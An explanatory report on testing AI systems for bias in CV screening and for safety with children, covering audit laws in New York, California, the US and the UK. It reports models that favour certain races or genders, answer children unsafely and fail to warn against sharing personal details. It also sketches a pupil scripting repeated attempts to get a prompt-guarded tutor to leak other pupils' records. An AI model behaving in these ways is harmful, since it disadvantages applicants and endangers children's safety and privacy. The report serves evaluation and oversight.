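In a paired test, the software processes the same CV twice with only the name changed. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts with nearly 5,000 made-up CVs. Those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Testing software this way takes little effort, and as in the earlier comparison of two workflow versions, only the pairs with different outcomes matter. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the software selects only the group A name in 28 pairs and only the group B name in 12. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The names therefore probably affect selection, but the selection rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points.

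Much larger tests are possible. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of 13 models 48,048 pairs of CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, covering 24,024 job postings. If a model's answer differed between the two CVs in 2% of pairs, this test would measure the gap between men and women to within about 0.13 percentage points, or slightly more because each posting appears twice.

Software that ignores names can still have a low impact ratio. It might mark people down for career breaks, which are more common among women, or favour graduates of a few universities. Changing names also doesn't help test for bias by age or disability. A paired test shows whether the software reacts to a name, while an impact ratio measures outcomes for real applicants. An employer needs both, but neither shows whether the software picks people who can do the job.

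### Experiments on CV screening

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, the differences would have changed a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

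Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a different pattern in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three models that match documents by meaning, using more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%.

The two studies had conflicting results for women, perhaps because they used different models for different tasks. Vendors have since replaced the models in both studies. An employer therefore can't assume that its own tool has either bias or is free of both, and should test the version it uses with its own prompt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put three hiring questions to models about identical CVs. The employer should also test every question it uses the model to answer, since a model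 could rate two people as equally qualified and still favour one when choosing whom to hire.

A human reviewer may not correct an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. With no advice or unbiased advice from a simulated AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI's advice favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

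### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bans employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer needs an audit if it relies on an automated tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Early screening counts, so the requirement would apply if a ranking alone decided which 40 CVs the recruiter read. An employer may not need an audit if it gives the recruiter's score the same weight as the tool's.

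The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

The audit must give selection rates and impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. That can miss bias among the highest scores. For example, if an employer picks interviewees from the top 10%, two groups might be equally likely to score above the median but not equally likely to reach the top 10%.

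An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. In one of the rule's examples, the data cover 168 people, so a group of four makes up 2.4% and its ratio must be published. In one such group, three of the four men score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had not, the group's rate would have fallen from 75% to 50%. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people to calculate it fairly precisely.

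The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

### What researchers and the state found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Missing documents don't prove that an employer broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it and outsiders can't check that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

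Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.80, and the reports left out another 20% because the groups were too small. The good results may partly reflect which employers chose to publish. In related interviews, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit but not posted it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. The 2024 study counted ratios instead of audits, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A full audit contains 23 ratios. If nine in 386 ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would have at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also occur by chance in small groups.

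Missing data is the more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex. In the earlier example, suppose another 20 people applied without stating their group. If all 20 belonged to group B, the impact ratio would be 0.57 if the tool rejected them all and 1.52 if it selected them all. Using the same method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the published ratios they could check might really be below 0.80. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others.

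Employers may use made-up test data when they don't have enough real data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. Some of this data consisted of scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how the tool treats anyone.

City officials found few of these problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones in the same set. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists.

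Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about. (Their firm, DCI, sells these audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.)

### Federal law is moving the other way

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, including the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A claimant must prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an alternative that works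 equally well for the employer with less unequal results.

Former EEOC leaders dispute this, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the disparate-impact provisions as enforceable, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that only one justice signed.

The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act itself. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and applicants can still sue. An employer that stops recording who applied and who got through would have little evidence to defend itself.

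### California's duties

California's Civil Rights Council rules, in force since October 2025, make it unlawful for an employer to use an automated system that discriminates, including through disparate impact, but they don't require an independent bias audit. The rules cover software that helps a person decide as well as software that makes the decision itself. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. If someone brings a claim, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A thorough independent audit could therefore help an employer's defence, but ignoring its findings could hurt that defence.

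Vendors also face legal risk. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face a California lawsuit over alleged bias in its screening tools.

California's privacy agency has adopted separate rules for businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which must comply with the requirements on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. These requirements apply when software fully or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as hiring. The employer must tell applicants before using the software, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let them opt out unless an exception applies. One exception applies if the employer lets applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

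To count as human involvement under these rules, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the top 40 CVs does none of this for the other 360 applicants.

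## Applications that use children's data

A school office can use a language model to summarise pupil records for teachers. A pupil can type questions into a homework tutor that the school bought. A ten-year-old at home can ask a general chatbot or search engine for help, and the company behind it may not know the user is a child.

| Use | Who is likely to see a mistake | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
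| Staff handle pupil records | A teacher, who may never have met the child | Whether summaries match the record, and who can open it |
| Children use a tool directly | The child, often alone | Conversations typical of each age group |
| Children use a general product unannounced | The child, often alone | The same questions with and without signs that a child is asking |

### Why the same mistake does more harm

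Suppose the office's model summarises "was hit by another pupil" as "hit another pupil". An adult who gets a wrong bill can query it, but this child will probably never see the summary, and a parent can't challenge it without knowing it exists. The record may go with the child to a new school and affect how teachers there treat them. Staff could correct the error in a minute if they noticed it, but the workflow belongs in the serious tier because the plausible harm is lasting.

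A child using a tool alone may also be unable to judge its advice. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) examined 65 answers to children's questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. In 16 of the answers, the model recommended turning to a parent or family member and gave no caveat. This is good advice for most worried children, but it is dangerous if that person is causing the harm.

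What counts as a failure also depends on the child's age. A short, simple answer about alcohol might suit a seven-year-old, but a 15-year-old who already drinks needs to hear about the risks and where to get help.

### What adult test cases miss

The energy supplier could pick test emails at random from its own inbox. Data protection law gives a school less freedom to reuse pupils' messages, and nobody should ask real children to type suicidal messages to test a chatbot. Testers therefore usually write test questions themselves or have a language model play the child.

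Adult questions are a poor substitute for children's because models answer differently when told that a child is asking. Arif and colleagues gave 13 models 500 questions suited to ages 7 to 11, and an AI judge scored out of five how well the answers suited a child of that age. The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing in the question suggested a child. When an instruction gave the user's age, every model scored above 3.8 and the best scored 4.98. The low scores partly reflect answers written for adults, which children also get when they use a general product without saying they are children. Nobody has calibrated this judge against experts' scores, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than the scores themselves.

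Even when the model was told the age, its answers often got worse over conversations of five questions, at about the same rate as when it wasn't told. Testing only single questions would miss this decline.

Tools that children talk to can also transcribe their speech incorrectly. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes two preschool studies of automatic transcription. One found word error rates of 14.7% for adults and 15.0% for children, and the other found 12% for adults and 18% for children. A school can't assume either result applies to its own classrooms.

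### Whether a model can play a child

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) simulated users in four age bands by varying the vocabulary, length and randomness of a model's messages. They found no significant difference between the simulated language and real children's in average utterance length, variety of words or depth of sentence structure. This is only weak evidence that the two are alike, because a test can fail to detect a real difference.

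Synthetic dialogues can match real ones on a few averages and still differ greatly in other ways. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, Bunzeck and Padovani (2026) compared another set of AI-written dialogues with recorded conversations. The vocabulary was similar, but fragments without a verb made up 31 to 46% of real utterances and under 5% of synthetic ones for ages five and over. The study is still in progress. It covers speech, so typed messages may differ less.

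In *Lilo* (2026), some of the children who tried a simulation said that its AI characters didn't talk like real children. One pointed out that children don't usually say "empathetic". Adults may be easier to convince. Three people rated 100 questions from the simulated child used by Arif and colleagues, and judged 70% clearly child-like and 26% child-like with minor problems.

Murali and colleagues argue that it is worrying if a model fails with a plausible user who writes simply and trusts it, though they don't claim to have replicated real children. This is a good reason to use simulated children to look for faults. But finding no faults doesn't establish a failure rate for real children, however many conversations the simulator produces.

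A school could add a small supervised trial, with parents' consent and harmless tasks. If 20 children each ask a homework tutor 15 questions, the school gets 300 real cases, but one child's questions tend to resemble each other. If results from the same child have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 cases give about as much information as 125 independent ones. The trial would be useful mainly for showing how pupils phrase things, so that testers can write better cases about dangerous subjects.

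### Tests of products that children already use

In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a simulated child held 1,144 conversations with 11 apps in 2026, and an AI judge failed 47% of the conversations. They covered 26 risks, such as grooming and emotional dependence, so 47% isn't the failure rate in everyday use. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the underlying models also failed in nearly half of the scenarios on average.

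KORA ran only four conversations per risk on each app. If an app passed all four, its failure rate for that risk could still be as high as 53%. The test is much better at finding faults that many apps share. For example, 10 of the 11 apps let a child give their full name, address and school routine without ever warning against sharing them.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* covers a general product. Between May and July 2026, researchers ran 2,624 tests of Google's two AI search features, using accounts registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. In 214 tests of each feature, the user's message called for a crisis line or medical referral. AI Overview, which appears above ordinary search results, gave one in 58% of those tests, and AI Mode, which is more conversational, did in 77%. Both features had access to accounts set up for minors, but in 60 searches about drugs or alcohol that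 called for a referral, they suggested talking to a trusted adult only twice.

*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google said it couldn't recreate or verify the findings. AI search can give different answers to the same question, so failing to reproduce one doesn't show that it never appeared. Axios also notes that Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though it says funders have no role in testing. Publishing every prompt and answer, as KORA does with its conversations, lets outsiders check the grading even when they can't reproduce the answers.

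### Dividing 300 cases by age

Suppose a school tests its homework tutor on 300 independent conversations and finds no failures. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is 1%, but the bound for each age group is much higher.

| How the school divides 300 clean cases | Cases in each group | Upper bound for each group |
|---|---|---|
| All ages together | 300 | 1.0% |
| Four age bands | 75 | 3.9% |
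| Four age bands and two languages | 37 or 38 | About 8% |
| Four age bands and four subjects | 18 or 19 | About 15% |

An AI tutor that fails in 4% of conversations with six- to eight-year-olds, but never with older children, would have an overall failure rate of only 1% if all four age bands used it equally.

Showing a failure rate below 1% in every band takes 299 test cases without a failure in each band, or 1,196 in total. To be 95% sure that all four bounds hold, the school has to divide the 5% risk of error among them, which raises the total to about 1,750.

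Murali and colleagues used 75 conversations for each of four models. If they divided these evenly across age bands, each model had about 19 per band. Average safety scores were lower for ages 6 to 8 (0.715 out of 1) than for ages 9 to 11 (0.797), but the results for any one model and age band are much less certain because they are based on so few conversations.

Record summaries don't need the same age bands, because adults write the notes whatever the pupil's age. The school would do better to divide those cases into attendance, medical and child-protection records, because mistakes in each have very different consequences.

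### Why a data leak needs a different test

A wrong answer usually affects one child, but a leak can expose the data of every pupil in the school and can't be undone. The two failures also have different causes, so an AI tutor could answer every question correctly and still give one pupil another's medical notes.

Suppose the tutor's model can search all pupil records, and the only safeguard is an instruction in its prompt to reveal just the current user's. After 300 attempts without a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1% per attempt. If the true rate is 0.5%, a pupil who runs a script with 500 attempts has a 92% chance of causing at least one leak. More test prompts would measure this weakness more precisely but would not remove it.

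It is better for ordinary software to check who has logged in and pass the model only the records that person may see. Somebody can then inspect the code and test every combination of user and record type. With five kinds of user and 20 kinds of record, that means 100 checks, plus tests that a teacher can't open the records of another teacher's class. The software should also process one pupil at a time, so that a summary can't mix two children's records.

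A security reviewer has to check the backups, staff accounts, the vendor's copies and whether the vendor trains on the data, as well as the model. One simple check is to add a record for a fictional pupil with a distinctive name, search for that name where it shouldn't appear, then delete the record and see whether any copies remain.

Conversation tests can still catch privacy failures within a conversation, such as a tool encouraging a child to share an address. But safety monitoring creates its own privacy risk. The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards, says tools for pupils should log prompts and responses and flag signs of distress. Those logs may be among the most sensitive data a school holds, so the standards also say that tools should store only the minimum needed and restrict access to authorised staff.

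### Current duties, and who checks them

In the US, the main privacy rule comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from them. A general chatbot can therefore fall outside the rule if its operator doesn't know a user's age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by 22 April 2026. They need a written security programme, can't keep children's data indefinitely, and must get separate parental consent to give the data to another company for training AI.

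Britain's Children's Code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, even services intended for adults. Companies must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to children and how the company will reduce them. The Department for Education notes that the code recommends user testing as part of this assessment, to learn whether children understand how a service uses their data.

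The department's own standards apply in England and were updated in January 2026. Some duties, including security, privacy and testing, cover tools for both staff and pupils. Others, such as filtering harmful content and limiting emotional dependence, apply only to tools that pupils use. Products for children should be tested with children, but the standards call only for "sufficient" testing and give no number of cases.

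The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether their systems are likely to harm people under 18. This requirement covers the education uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but not every product a child might use.

| Rules | Who normally does the first check | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | The company | The FTC and state attorneys general can investigate; members of approved industry schemes get a yearly review |
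| Children's Code | The company, through its impact assessment | The UK's data protection regulator can investigate; certification is voluntary |
| UK education standards | The supplier | Schools can ask for evidence, but the standards don't require an outside test |
| AI Act, for listed education uses | The provider | Authorities can check after launch |

### California's new audit law

California now requires outside audits of some chatbots. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which includes the full text, the governor signed the law on 10 September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, broadly those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It doesn't cover a school's record software.

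From July 2027, companies that let under-18s use such a chatbot must assess the risks to them before launching it or substantially changing it. By January 2028, they must test whether real children and parents can find and use the safety features. The first independent audit is due by January 2029 or before launch, whichever is later, with another every two years. A substantial change requires an earlier audit only if the company's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, which gives the company some control over the timing of audits.

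Earlier proposals differed from the final law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a version of the bill with annual audits, and the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot proposal from January, called for independent audits with reports to the state. The final law gives the attorney general a summary and the power to request the full report for cause, but the public sees only a high-level summary. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032, which may leave out many smaller companion apps.

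The law contains two versions of its audit rules. One is designed to work alongside AB 1405, a separate law on registering AI auditors, and will apply if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and California laws would normally take effect in time to meet that deadline.

### Audit, certificate or self-assessment

Self-assessment is quick, and the supplier knows its product best. Teachmate (2026), which makes AI tools for teachers, published a table of how it meets each of the Department for Education's standards. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop those standards. Their experience is useful, but a school can't tell from such a table how often the product fails.

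A certificate could save each school from repeating the same checks, provided the standard is precise enough for a product to fail it. The UK education standards may not be that precise yet. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for examples to help explain what the standards mean in practice. Certificates for data handling also give little information about a chatbot's answers. KORA warns that its safety score is neither a certification nor a measure of legal compliance.

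The case for a mandatory audit is strongest when children confide in a product. The harm can be grave, a child is unlikely to contest it, and the company gains from launching. California's audits, however, focus on a company's controls and policies. The auditor must describe how the company tested its safeguards but doesn't have to test the chatbot in new conversations. KORA found that apps' filters, policies and parental controls looked safer than their conversations, so an audit without new conversations could miss the worst failures.

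An auditor should run new conversations for each age band. Reading 1,196 of them at five minutes each would take about 100 hours, and a company with $500 million in revenue can easily pay for that work. If the supplier of a homework tutor is small, schools could share the cost of one outside test. For record software that only staff use, the money would be better spent on an independent security review and on having a teacher check random summaries against the original records.
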